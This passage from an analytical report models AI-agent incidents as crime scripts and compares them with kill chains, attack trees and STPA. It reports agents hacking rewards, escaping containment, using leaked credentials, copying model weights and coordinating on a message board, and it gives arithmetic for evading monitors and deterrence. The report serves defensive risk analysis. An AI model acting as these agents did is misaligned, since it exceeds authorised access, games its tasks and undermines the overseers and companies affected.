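Here s₁ is success in the first scene, and the bar means "given". In the copying experiment by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 took control of the target in all 36 runs, copied the weights in 8, and got a working copy running in 2 of those 8. The three chances are 100, 22 and 25 percent, and their product is 5.6 percent, or 2 in 36.

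Halving any one of these chances halves the total, wherever the scene comes in the script. Early scenes are therefore no better to target by this calculation, although an actor stopped late may already have done damage. The calculation assumes that the other chances stay the same. If better isolation stops only the clumsier agents, those that still get out will be more likely than average to succeed in later scenes.

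With several independent routes to the same result, the agent fails only if every route fails:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

If an agent tries three independent routes, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 percent. Closing one route lowers this to 19 percent. Suppose the agent needs a credential before it can try any of them. A control that cuts its chance of getting the credential from 100 to 50 percent lowers its chance of success from 27.1 to 13.6 percent, which is a larger reduction than closing one route.

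The second formula assumes that the agent tries every route. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this case from one in which an attacker can attempt only one technique. If an agent can try only one route, and that route has a 10 percent chance of success, the agent's overall chance is 10 percent however many routes exist. Closing that route achieves nothing if the agent switches to an equally good one, which is complete displacement. The agents in the July intrusion could keep trying for days, so the formula's assumption fits them better.

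### A simulation based on the July intrusion

*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) models the Hugging Face case as a chain of five stages: reward hacking, escape from containment, usable access, persistence and failure of detection. It uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs and counts the outcomes.

Each run draws seven numbers between 0 and 1. Three describe the agent and its task (capability, reward pressure and task difficulty), and four give the strength of the controls (isolation, credential control, monitoring and authorisation). The numbers come from beta distributions, whose two parameters determine where the values cluster. Capability follows Beta(5,3), averaging 0.63, while reward pressure and difficulty follow Beta(4,3), averaging 0.57. A weak control follows Beta(2,5), averaging 0.29, and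 a strong one follows Beta(7,2) or Beta(8,2), averaging about 0.8.

Five equations convert these numbers into a chance for each stage. The one for escape is:

log-odds of escape = −2.2 + 2.1 × capability + 1.4 × isolation weakness

Weakness is one minus strength. At average inputs, the equation gives a 53 percent chance of escape under weak isolation and 36 percent under strong isolation. The program then simulates each stage at random, using that stage's probability of success, and counts an incident only if all five stages succeed. Ozer and colleagues ran this simulation 100,000 times for each of four configurations.

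| Configuration | Simulated incident rate | Compared with weak controls |
|---|---|---|
| Weak controls | 2.498% | 100% |
| Strong network isolation only | 1.868% | 75% |
| Strong monitoring only | 1.093% | 44% |
| Layered: all four controls strong | 0.301% | 12% |

Ozer and colleagues offer these results as a comparison of controls. The results are not estimates of how often real agents break into companies, because the team chose the distributions and equations by judgement and fitted nothing to data from OpenAI, Hugging Face or any group of deployed systems. The interval around the first figure, 2.401 to 2.595 percent, covers only the randomness of the simulation.

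### How far the assumptions decide the result

Even the comparison depends heavily on how the equations are set up. Monitoring does better than isolation largely because it appears in two of the five equations, persistence and detection, while isolation appears in one. Someone who thought isolation also made stolen access harder to keep would add it to a second equation, which might change the order.

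To check robustness, Ozer and colleagues ran 300 trials, changing every coefficient at random by up to 25 percent in each. Layered controls had the lowest rate and weak controls the highest every time. This ranking could hardly have come out differently, because a 25 percent change can't turn a helpful control into a harmful one, and the layered configuration is at least as strong as the others on all four controls. The size of the reduction from weak to layered controls is more informative. It ranged from 74 to 98 percent, with a median of 87. But the check did not vary the input distributions or the choice of which control affects which stage.

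None of the four controls affects the first stage, reward hacking, so the simulation can't show what a developer would gain from fixing impossible tasks or giving agents an honest way to stop. The chain formula gives a rough estimate of that gain. If a measure halved the chance of reward hacking and changed nothing else, the weak-controls rate would fall to about 1.25 percent, nearly as low as with strong monitoring.

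The first stage is also the easiest to compare with evidence. The equations imply that the average agent hacks its reward about 37 percent of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that models cheated unprompted in AISI's cyber evaluations, at rates from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Replacing 37 percent with 12 would cut the weak-controls rate to about 0.8 percent, but the ratios between configurations would barely change. AISI also found no clear link between capability and cheating, whereas in the simulation more capable agents hack their rewards more often. The two settings are only loosely comparable, since the July agents had many impossible tasks and may have cheated far more.

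Ozer and colleagues compare their range with an experiment in which models completed a full sequence of reward tampering in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.137 percent), and conclude that the range is not off by orders of magnitude. The comparison supports very little, because their rate under weak controls is 18 times the experiment's rate and the experiment measured a different kind of event.

### Scenes that succeed together

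In the simulation, capability raises the chance of success in four of the five stages. An agent that is good at escaping is therefore likely to be good at getting access too, so multiplying the average chances for each stage underestimates how often agents complete the whole script. Suppose half of all agents succeed at each of four stages 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. The average for each stage is 50 percent, and multiplying the four averages gives 6 percent. The true rate is 33 percent, because the more capable half completes all four stages about two times in three and the other half almost never does.

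The gap is much smaller in Ozer and colleagues' model, where capability varies less. Multiplying the average chances gives about 2.2 percent under weak controls and 0.25 percent under layered controls, while the simulation gives 2.5 and 0.30 percent. Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that the links could be stronger in practice, for instance if one misconfiguration weakened isolation, credentials and monitoring together.

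Tests on a simulated corporate network show how much a model's capability can affect its success at a long script. AISI reports that, with the same token budget, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of a 32-step attack, while Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. An analyst who had cautiously given each step a 90 percent chance of success would have predicted a 3.4 percent chance of completing the attack. A 60 percent chance requires an average of more than 98 percent per step.

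The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes this kind of mistake in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*. People asked for the chance of a late stage tend to forget how much success at the earlier stages should change their estimate. They also overlook other routes and prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimates about reviving frozen bodies Yudkowsky had used as an example, replied that his figures were already conditional and that he wanted more cases before calling the method a fallacy. TFD points out in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* that the opposite error is also possible. Someone who lists 20 independent routes and gives each a 5 percent chance gets a 64 percent chance that at least one works.

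The level of detail in a crime script can therefore affect the estimate. For the same offence, an analyst who assigns every scene a probability of 50 percent gets 6 percent from a four-scene script and 0.2 percent from Cornish's nine-scene script.

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) say that most current models assume independence and that this is "rarely justified". However, modelling the dependencies takes a lot of work because the number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from 10 for five quantities to 45 for ten. Murray and colleagues reduce this work by asking experts for the probability of each step given both the previous step and the AI system's score on a benchmark. Including the score accounts for part of the effect that capability has on all the steps.

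Safeguards can fail together as well. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail 10 percent of the time, and nine of the safeguards add nothing. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety engineering at the Large Hadron Collider, treats the cases in between by separating out the shared cause. For two barriers:

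P(both fail) = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂

Here c is the chance that one cause defeats both barriers, and q₁ and q₂ are their separate chances of failing otherwise. If each fails separately 1 percent of the time, both fail once in 10,000 cases. Adding a shared cause with a 0.5 percent chance raises that about fiftyfold, to 0.51 percent, and making either barrier stronger would then barely reduce it.

Using the same model for an AI monitor and the agents it watches is one possible shared cause of failure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents wrote 48 programs to the same specification and many failed on the same inputs. It also cites other work in which models' errors became more similar as the models became more capable. A developer adding a second monitor may therefore gain more from one that works differently, such as a simple limit on network traffic,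 than from another copy of a good monitor.

### Twelve hundred attempts

A rate that looks small for one agent can be large for a crowd. About 1,200 agents used the main message board in July. If each had an independent 0.301 percent chance of causing an incident, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − (1 − 0.00301)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

The expected number of incidents is 3.6 under layered controls, against 30 under weak controls. Layered controls would therefore prevent 88 percent of incidents but still leave a developer with a 97 percent chance of at least one. Which figure matters more depends on what one success leads to. If each incident harms a single company, going from 30 to 3.6 is a great improvement. If the first successful agent can hand its access to all the others, the 97 percent chance matters more. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would require a success rate of about 0.004 percent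 per agent, one seventieth of the rate under layered controls.

Real instances are not independent, however. They run the same model, often in the same kind of sandbox and under the same monitor, so what works for one tends to work for others. If all 1,200 agents shared a single draw of the inputs in Ozer and colleagues' model, the expected number of incidents would still be 3.6, but the chance of at least one would fall to about 85 percent. This is because the incidents would be concentrated in fewer tests.

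Communication has a different effect, because one agent's success raises the next agent's chances. Wijk and colleagues found that the July agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that traced back to the same coordinator. Once one agent had posted working credentials, the others no longer needed to find their own to get access.

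Putting an average success rate into the formula for independent attempts can overstate what repeated attempts achieve against a well-defended target. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines how often models solve mathematics problems, or comply with harmful requests, over many tries. On any single problem, the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of tries. Averaged over many problems, it can fall much more slowly, because some problems have a tiny chance of success on each try.

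### Measuring a scene instead of guessing

Murray and colleagues got their numbers from cybersecurity specialists. They approached 43, nine agreed to take part, and each had to give 50 estimates for a single ransomware scenario. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes a small test of expert review in which the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, and he objected to all three. This is reassuring about ordinary cybercrime, which has a long record to compare estimates against, but scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system have no pre-AI record to start from.

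Experiments can supply some of what is missing. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) presents ROGUE-AI, a system that tests a published incident report's claim about what caused the incident. AI agents build an offline copy of the reported situation and a matched control that lacks only the feature the report blames. A model from another company reviews the build. Ordinary code, which the agents can't persuade, checks the files or accounts afterwards for evidence of harm.

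One report concerned a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a customer's live database. In the rebuilt version, running the project's tests wipes the live data. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database. The effect of the hazard is the difference between two rates:

effect = P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it)

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five current models three times in each condition. The models caused harm in 18 to 33 percent of sessions with the hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1 percent without it. The five models reproduced the harm in 57 of the 108 replications. The paper also reports a more generous figure of 89 percent, which includes another 39 replications that needed older or weaker models, or changes to the replication.

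Some replications closely match scenes in the script for resource acquisition. In one based on an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australian health data, the models used a browser's saved login to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 control sessions. Another replication, of the start of the Hugging Face case, used 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in separate containers. Half could not finish because their decryption keys had supposedly gone to other agents. A line in a configuration file listed a message board, and 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests there, the first after 62 seconds. When the line instead listed a read-only copy of some files, no agent posted. The agents could read one another's messages, so the 11 are not independent results, but the contrast suggests that hiding a shared channel can interrupt the sharing step. Wang and colleagues could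 not rebuild the escape that followed, because it depended on flaws in OpenAI's systems.

The same method can test an intervention. On the replications that each model failed most often, a note after every tool output that named the hazard and its consequence cut harm to 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the harm rate was still as high as 62 percent for the other models. With a neutral note of the same length, the rate was between 83 and 98 percent for all five models. Requiring a simulated user to confirm actions eliminated harm in the sessions where it was tried. With confirmation, GPT-5.6-luna finished only 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without a defence, while the other four models finished a larger share of their tasks than they did without it.

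Each replication cost an average of $3.28, and rerunning the whole set on one model costs between $0.54 and $47. At these prices, a developer could afford far more than three sessions per condition, and would need them, because the true rate of harm could still be about 20 percent even if 15 sessions produced none. Measuring scenes separately is more practical because it takes fewer sessions. A few dozen give a usable estimate for a scene that succeeds 30 percent of the time, whereas showing directly that a whole script succeeds less than 0.3 percent of the time would take about 1,000 attempts without a success.

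For the chain formula, though, sessions must start with agents that have already got through the earlier scenes. Wang and colleagues did something close to this. They stopped 208 harmful sessions just before the first harmful step and let the same model choose again, with one detail changed each time. In 118 of the sessions, at least one change reduced the harm by half or more.

Differences between replications explained 75 percent of the variation in harm, while differences between the five models explained only 2 percent. A rate measured in one setting is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in another, even for the same model. In twelve replications, no model reproduced the harm. Seven of these concerned destructive commands or cloud operations, and the original reports gave little detail about what had led the agent to the harmful step. Three others concerned agents leaving a test environment,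 and the rebuilt task gave them no reason to try to reach an outside machine. All these rates apply only once an agent has encountered the hazard. To predict incidents per year, a developer would also need to know how often its agents encounter one, which it can learn only from its own logs.

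## Crime scripts compared with kill chains, attack trees and hazard analysis

Engineers had methods for describing break-ins and accidents step by step long before anyone wrote a crime script for an AI agent. A crime script is therefore worth writing only if it leads to measures those methods would miss, or to the same measures with less work.

Suppose an operator asks an agent to download a dataset, and the website refuses the request. The agent finds a working access key that somebody left in public code, logs in to the website owner's server and copies the data. In Cornish's terms, the refusal falls under preparation, the search for a key under the instrumental precondition, the login under instrumental actualisation and the copying under the doing scene.

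### The kill chain

In 2011, three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, published the intrusion kill chain in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They adapted it from a US military procedure for attacking targets, and divided an intrusion into seven phases:

1. Reconnaissance: the intruder chooses and researches a target.
2. Weaponization: the intruder builds malware into something deliverable, such as a PDF.
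3. Delivery: the file arrives, usually by email, website or USB drive.
4. Exploitation: a software flaw or an unwary user sets off the code.
5. Installation: the malware creates a lasting way in.
6. Command and control: the infected machine contacts the intruder for instructions.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what they came for, typically stealing data.

In the example, the search for a key is reconnaissance and the copying is an action on objectives. The login fits exploitation only loosely, and the other four phases are empty because the agent sent no malware. The website's refusal comes before the chain starts, so it doesn't appear in it.

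Hutchins and colleagues argue that "just one mitigation" breaks the chain, but their own illustration suggests that it stops one attempt and the intruders come back with another. In their example, defenders block the delivery of an attack in December and discover a new exploit. In March, the intruders use the same exploit but change their malware and its delivery, which gets them past the earlier defences, though another mitigation is in place.

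Ife and colleagues call the kill chain an example of a crime script. It fits the definition used here because it lists, in order, the steps an intruder must take. Hutchins and colleagues include an application of situational crime prevention to insider threats among the models related to their kill chain. Security staff have therefore used a kind of crime script for years, so the argument for using Cornish's version has to be based on what the kill chain leaves out.

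It also follows that the kill chain is best treated as a track. It describes patient intruders who deliver malware, so it fits an attack that uses a stolen key badly, just as a script for subway mugging fits a bank robbery badly. The sensible response is to write another track. Muller (2024), in *Cybersecurity in practice*, argues that the kill chain also shapes what people regard as a threat. At an AI developer, an analyst who starts by assuming an outside aggressor may never list the company's own agent as a threat.

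### ATT&CK and ATLAS

MITRE (2026), a non-profit American research organisation, describes ATT&CK as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques drawn from real-world observations. A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as initial access, and a technique is a way of achieving it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October version for company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. ATT&CK is a catalogue, so it does not prescribe an order.

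ATT&CK describes the middle of the example precisely. Searching public code is a form of reconnaissance, and logging in with someone else's key comes under Valid Accounts. A security team can look up how to detect both. But ATT&CK has no technique for a failed download, because that is not an attack.

ATT&CK can accommodate an AI system as the attacker. The security company Deepwatch recorded the July intrusion this way, entering "Autonomous OpenAI Evaluation Agent" as the intrusion set, a field that normally identifies a group of human attackers. But ATT&CK's catalogue of techniques does not capture how an attacker combines them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) applied ATT&CK to the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, and all 13,873 observations fitted the catalogue. Yet the most dangerous actor, which ran an espionage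 campaign through Claude Code, used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk actors. It stood out because it had built software that let the model carry out many stages and choose the next move itself.

Anthropic devised the risk score behind that ranking, but the point holds without it. A list of techniques looks the same whether a person worked through it in a month or an agent did so overnight. A crime script would at least show the order of the steps and who took each one. MITRE has since added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, which may partly solve this problem.

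*ATLAS* (MITRE, 2026) is MITRE's companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems, and most of its 16 tactics treat the AI system as the target. Its Credential Access tactic covers the stolen key, but the server in the example runs no AI, so most of the catalogue is irrelevant. ATLAS would be much more useful if hidden instructions in a web page had hijacked the agent. In February, MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to map incidents involving OpenClaw agents, drew the attack flow and identified "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on, which are the same as intervention points.

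### Attack trees

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and works backwards. Bruce Schneier popularised the method in 1999. The goal is the root, and each branch is a way to reach it. An OR node needs only one of its branches to succeed, while an AND node needs all of them. If an analyst estimates the effort for each step, the cheapest attack follows from two rules:

- effort at an OR node = the smallest effort among its branches
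- effort at an AND node = the sum of the efforts of its branches

Suppose the root is "copy the dataset". The agent can find a key in 40 actions and log in with one more, get an account under an invented name in 200, or exploit a flaw in the server in 500. The shortest attack takes 41 actions. Repairing the flaw leaves that figure unchanged, but revoking the key raises it to 200, and the agent might then try to get an account under an invented name. A script can list these alternatives as tracks, but a tree makes them much easier to compare.

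The tree omits reporting the failure and stopping, which might take the agent a single action, because doing so doesn't lead to the root. This omission is serious because an analyst who works only from the tree will compare ways to block the agent and may never consider giving it an honest alternative.

### Hazard analysis

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) comes from safety engineering, where an accident can happen even though no part has broken. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes its four stages. Analysts first identify the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who can give orders to whom and what information comes back. Next, they work out how each order could be unsafe. Finally, they write loss scenarios that explain how the unsafe orders might come about.

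In the example, the loss is exposure of the owner's data, and the hazard is an agent with access nobody gave it. One of the orders is the operator's instruction to stop the agent. Mylius lists four ways any order can be unsafe, and they are applied here to that instruction.

| Problem with the order | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The operator sees an alert about the login and lets the task continue |
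| Giving it creates a hazard | The agent stops, but its login stays open for another agent to use |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent has already copied the data |
| It lasts for the wrong length of time | The operator lifts the pause before the owner revokes the key |

OpenAI's staff made the first of these mistakes after the alert on June 27. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) had described a similar mistake that same month. In its analysis of a generic AI developer, the safety team orders an instance to stop only after the instance has done harm, either because the decision procedure is slow or because the warning reaches the team late. This is less of a prediction than it seems, since analysts consider lateness for every order. But doing so leads them to ask about the people who receive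 an alert, which neither the kill chain nor an attack tree would do.

### The example side by side

| Method | The download fails | The agent finds a key | The agent logs in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime script | Preparation: the agent has no accepted way to report failure | Instrumental precondition: a working key is public | Instrumental actualisation: the server accepts the key |
| Kill chain | Missing | Reconnaissance | Exploitation, loosely |
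| ATT&CK | Missing | A reconnaissance technique | Valid Accounts |
| ATLAS | Missing | Credential Access | Mostly outside its scope |
| Attack tree | Missing, or a note on why the goal arose | One step on one branch | The next step on that branch |
| STPA | The operator does not learn of the failure | The owner does not revoke the key | The order to stop comes too late |

Only the script and STPA have a natural place to record the failed download. A crime script analyst asks what the agent lacked at that moment, whereas an STPA analyst asks who should have known about it and what they could have done.

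### What scripts add

Supporters of crime scripts say that scripts cover more than the technical attack. This is only partly an advantage over ATT&CK, which also includes reconnaissance and resource gathering beforehand, and theft and damage afterwards. It leaves out the legitimate work that came first. This matters little for human intruders, who generally set out to intrude, but in the 2026 incidents the trouble often began during that work.

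Crime scripts cover third parties better than kill chains do. Hutchins and colleagues drew up a grid of their seven phases against six kinds of defensive action, from detecting an intruder to destroying their capability, and filled 22 of the 42 cells. Twenty-one of the entries are technical measures such as firewalls and audit logs, and the other is a vigilant user. The grid has no entry for anyone like the software maintainer who refused malicious code in AISI's tests, or the registry whose account checks delayed Mythos 5. A script includes such third parties because its author has to name the cast and setting of every scene.

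The claim that scripts record conditions as well as techniques is weaker, because attack trees also record conditions. An AND node lists conditions that must all be met, often more strictly than a prose script does.

Bancroft's *An introduction to crime script analysis* presents scripts as a way to find what facilitates a crime and use it to interrupt the crime. The defensive grid has the same purpose, and ATT&CK has 44 mitigations for company networks. The approaches differ in the kinds of measure that people are likely to consider. Situational prevention includes provocations and excuses, so it leads analysts to consider solvable tasks and clear scope statements as well as locks. This helps only if they use the whole list, including provocations, for which Willison found few measures.

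### Loops, parallel work and ignored warnings

The restriction to linear order comes more from the usual table format than from scripts themselves. Madarie, Weulen Kranenbarg and de Poot (2025), in *Examining the cyclical nature of crimes*, interviewed cybersecurity experts and produced a looped script of data theft from company networks. In the format Alrimawi and colleagues developed, scenes can be partially ordered, so that some must follow others while the rest can happen in any order or at once. Either a looped or a partially ordered script would have suited the July intrusion better than a nine-row table.

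Attack Flow, a similar tool for security engineers, links ATT&CK techniques into a diagram with branches and loops. Cisco Talos, a security research group, considers the kill chain too rigid for many attacks and Attack Flow daunting for non-technical readers, and offers crime scripts as an alternative. Scripts may not remain easier to read for long, since MITRE now presents the fourth version of Attack Flow as a way to communicate with executives too, and a script that showed every loop and parallel branch would also be daunting.

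Ignored warnings are harder to fit into a crime script. A script can mark June 27 as a missed chance, but its scenes follow the actor. Explaining why the chance was missed requires knowing what the staff knew, whether they had authority to stop the test, and what they thought the alert meant. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI developers mention a power to pause or restrict a deployment in their public documents without saying who holds it. The researchers acknowledge that somebody may hold it privately, but an outsider can't check.

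They also used a method called FRAM to study how ordinary work gradually weakens safeguards. Staff grant exceptions, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and review more code with the same number of people. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken several safeguards at once. A crime script has no scene that represents this process. But FRAM is based on the assumption that everyone involved is doing their best, so it is poorly suited to analyzing an agent that is searching for gaps in the safeguards.

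STPA also has gaps. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues say in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) that their framework does not yet fully address systems with several AI agents or without a single controller. An analyst could include the July message board in a control structure, but would still have to work out how hundreds of agents influenced one another.

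### A staged model of AI-assisted fraud

Script-like analysis is easier when the offender is human and AI is one of the tools. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) uses this kind of analysis to decide what to test. It draws on Britain's fraud law, past incidents and crime-script studies to divide fraud into six stages: planning, gathering information about targets, falsification, engaging the victim, evading detection and scaling up. Police and policy experts checked the stages against their experience.

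The researchers then wrote two questions per stage for romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft, and put them to 14 language models. In 88.5 percent of 20,088 evaluations, the model refused or gave nothing a fraudster could readily use. In 5.6 percent, the answer contained material that was at least ready for immediate use. That figure was 22.5 percent for models that third parties had modified to remove their safeguards. The models date from 2025 or earlier and the tests covered only text, so the results are weak evidence about current systems or faked video.

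The stages separate activities that a security catalogue groups together. When Mai and colleagues matched the stages to a list of AI-related attack techniques, falsification and engagement both came under social engineering. But they offer quite different opportunities for prevention, since a dating site can remove a false profile, while a bank may be the last to see the payment the victim has agreed to make.

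But the team's statistical analysis compares AI models, types of fraud and ways of asking, and doesn't include the stage of the fraud as a variable. It therefore can't show at which stage AI helps most, which someone choosing where to intervene would want to know. The model of fraud also assumes an offender who plans from the start. An agent that uses a leaked key after a download fails has no such planning stage, so its script has to begin with the job it was given.

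### Choosing a method

A script is enough on its own when the sequence is short and fairly well known, and the main question is which organisation should interrupt it. For example, a package registry reviewing its sign-up process needs to know what an agent does before and after it registers, but not how the agent's developer handles alerts.

In most other cases it makes sense to start with a script and add another method where the script lacks detail. If a scene, such as getting a credential, can happen in many ways, an attack tree helps to compare them. ATT&CK labels on the technical scenes help a security team find known ways to detect them. Where a measure depends on someone responding to an alarm, STPA's four questions can be used to check whether the response would work. The extra work can be considerable. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time,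 on STPA. Google judged, with hindsight, that fixing the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

A crime script is sometimes the wrong place to start. A team dealing with malware on its network will do better with ATT&CK, and one worried about poisoned training data will do better with ATLAS. If the concern is that people are slowly losing the ability to check what AI systems do, there may be no offence to divide into scenes. Carlucci and colleagues say that no established framework breaks loss of control into quantifiable steps. A script for stealing credentials or escaping a sandbox supplies some of those steps, but only for routes that involve an action by an agent that can be logged as unauthorised.

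## Where assumptions about motive, cost and punishment fail

Situational prevention assumes an offender who weighs his own effort, risk and reward, fears punishment and usually knows he is breaking a rule. It also assumes that his character is harder to change than his surroundings. Campedelli warns that applying criminologists' theories to machines presupposes something like agency, intention and a capacity to learn, assumptions he regards as far from settled. Revoking a credential doesn't depend on these assumptions, but warnings, audits and penalties work only if the actor responds to them.

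### Comparing a rogue plan with an honest one

Carlsmith makes the best case for treating an AI system's conduct as a rational choice. In his account, whether a system goes rogue (seeks power in unintended ways) or takes its best honest option depends on its chance of success and four attitudes. Satisfaction is how good the system finds the honest option, and ambition is how much it values the power it would gain. Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power, such as lying. Failure aversion is how much it dislikes trying and failing.

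Simple arithmetic shows how these interact, although Carlsmith doesn't assume that an AI system calculates so strictly. If p is the chance of success, the system goes rogue when:

p × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − p) × failure aversion > satisfaction

In a version of his example with invented values, the employee who could hack her company's payment system values the money at 10 and her present job at 1. Her distaste for stealing takes 3 off the value of success, leaving 7, and failure would be worth −6. At even odds the theft is worth 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 6 = 0.5, which is less than her job, so she stays honest. She would steal only if her chance of success were above about 54 percent.

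Some AI conduct fits this description. Lemieux and Abouzeid find signs that the model compared options in the leaked-key case, where it changed tactics and moved to easier routes. The July agents also acted on the reward they expected when they held back flags that would have passed.

The framework applies only to a system that makes plans, acts on them and considers a rogue plan in the first place. Carlsmith points out that someone who has never thought of embezzling might reject the idea at once or might find it attractive, and only someone who would reject it is safe to rely on. He adds that most of the framework's terms stop mattering if a system could take over the world easily and in many ways, because it would have little reason to fear failure and could choose a path that avoided its inhibitions. Barriers can therefore influence a system's choice only while its attempt might plausibly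 fail.

### When failure costs the actor nothing

Unlike the employee, an instance has no job, savings or freedom to lose. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that the developer, the testing partner and the victim bear the consequences of its misconduct.

Setting failure aversion to zero in the example, with the other values unchanged, lowers the chance of success the actor needs from 54 percent to 14 percent. A control that cut an attempt's chance of success from 60 percent to 20 percent would therefore deter the employee but not the agent. The agent would keep trying, though the control would stop most of its attempts.

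Effort also affects an agent differently. A burglar gets tired and may give up after a few minutes at a window that won't open, whereas an agent uses computing time that somebody else pays for. Self-control theory, which explains much crime by impulsiveness, would predict that offenders give up easily, but Lemieux and Abouzeid find that persistence was the striking feature of the 2026 incidents. Delay alone is therefore unlikely to make an agent give up before its budget runs out.

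An instance can still have something at stake if it cares about finishing its task and getting caught would prevent that. This gives it a reason to be careful only if it has an honest way to succeed. On an impossible task, the honest option may offer almost no satisfaction, so even a small chance of success is worth taking. Most of the July agents that volunteered for risky experiments thought they had already failed. In the example, raising the satisfaction from the honest option from 1 to 3, perhaps by giving credit for an accurate report that the task is broken, raises the chance of success the agent needs to justify the risk from 14 to 43 percent. Improving the honest option can therefore influence an actor that has nothing to lose and so can't be deterred by threats.

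### Threatening an agent, stopping it and retraining it

Deterrence works before an act, because the actor expects a sanction. Incapacitation removes the means to act, as when a developer stops an instance or revokes its key, and it works even if the actor expected nothing. Retraining changes how later instances tend to behave. People may call all three "punishing" a model, but only deterrence requires the model to anticipate a sanction and want to avoid it. Carlsmith similarly says in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* that updating a model's weights after bad behaviour is not necessarily a threat, but becomes one if the main reason for doing it is that the model doesn't want it.

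Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *'Hard AI Crime'*, argue that deterrence may suit machines better than people. Their example is a trading agent, told only to maximise profit, that learns to place large orders and then cancel them, misleading other traders. No human intended this, and the agent can't respond to moral reasons, so nobody can fairly be blamed under criminal law. Economists have long assumed that offenders weigh the punishment before they act. Critics reply that people are less rational than this, and that they have a right not to be used merely as a means of deterring others. Nerantzi and Sartor think neither objection applies to a program that maximises a number.

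In one worked example, an agent earns 2 units by trading honestly and 10 by manipulating the market undetected. If the manipulation is detected, damage to the agent's reputation reduces the gain to 8. With a 20 percent chance of detection, the expected value of manipulation is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6, so the agent manipulates the market. A sanction of 100 units on detection lowers the expected value to 0.2 × (−92) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4, so the agent trades honestly.

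Any sanction above 38 would have been enough, but even a sanction of 100 stops working once the chance of detection falls below about 8 percent, and the chance can be far lower. Carlsmith considers an AI system that needs only five unnoticed actions to escape, under an overseer who checks one action in 1,000. The system avoids every check 99.5 percent of the time. At that rate of detection, the sanction in the trading example would have to be about 1,600. Nerantzi and Sartor themselves oppose extreme sanctions, partly because the system that imposes them may blame an innocent agent.

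A larger difficulty is that their agent has an explicit utility formula from which someone can subtract the sanction. They acknowledge that such agents are still rare and mostly found in laboratories. A language model has no obvious place to enter the number, so its developer has to produce the effect through training or state the sanction in the prompt. Lemieux and Abouzeid reply that training penalties may teach a model to hide the sign the developer penalises and continue the conduct, if those penalties are the only sanction.

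Stating the sanction in a prompt can also reduce compliance. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 language models recommend suppliers for a simulated company. A state regulation required certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and an uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten models complied every time. When the prompt also said that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 percent for Gemma 4, although five models still complied every time.

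A model that consistently minimised cost would have broken the rule in both conditions, since breaking it costs even less without a fine. The models that changed between conditions therefore weren't simply minimising cost. Stating a fine seems to have turned the rule from a prohibition into a cost to be weighed against others. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, in which more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine. The experiment covers only single recommendations in a chat, mostly by open-weight models, and the company would have paid the fine, not the agent.

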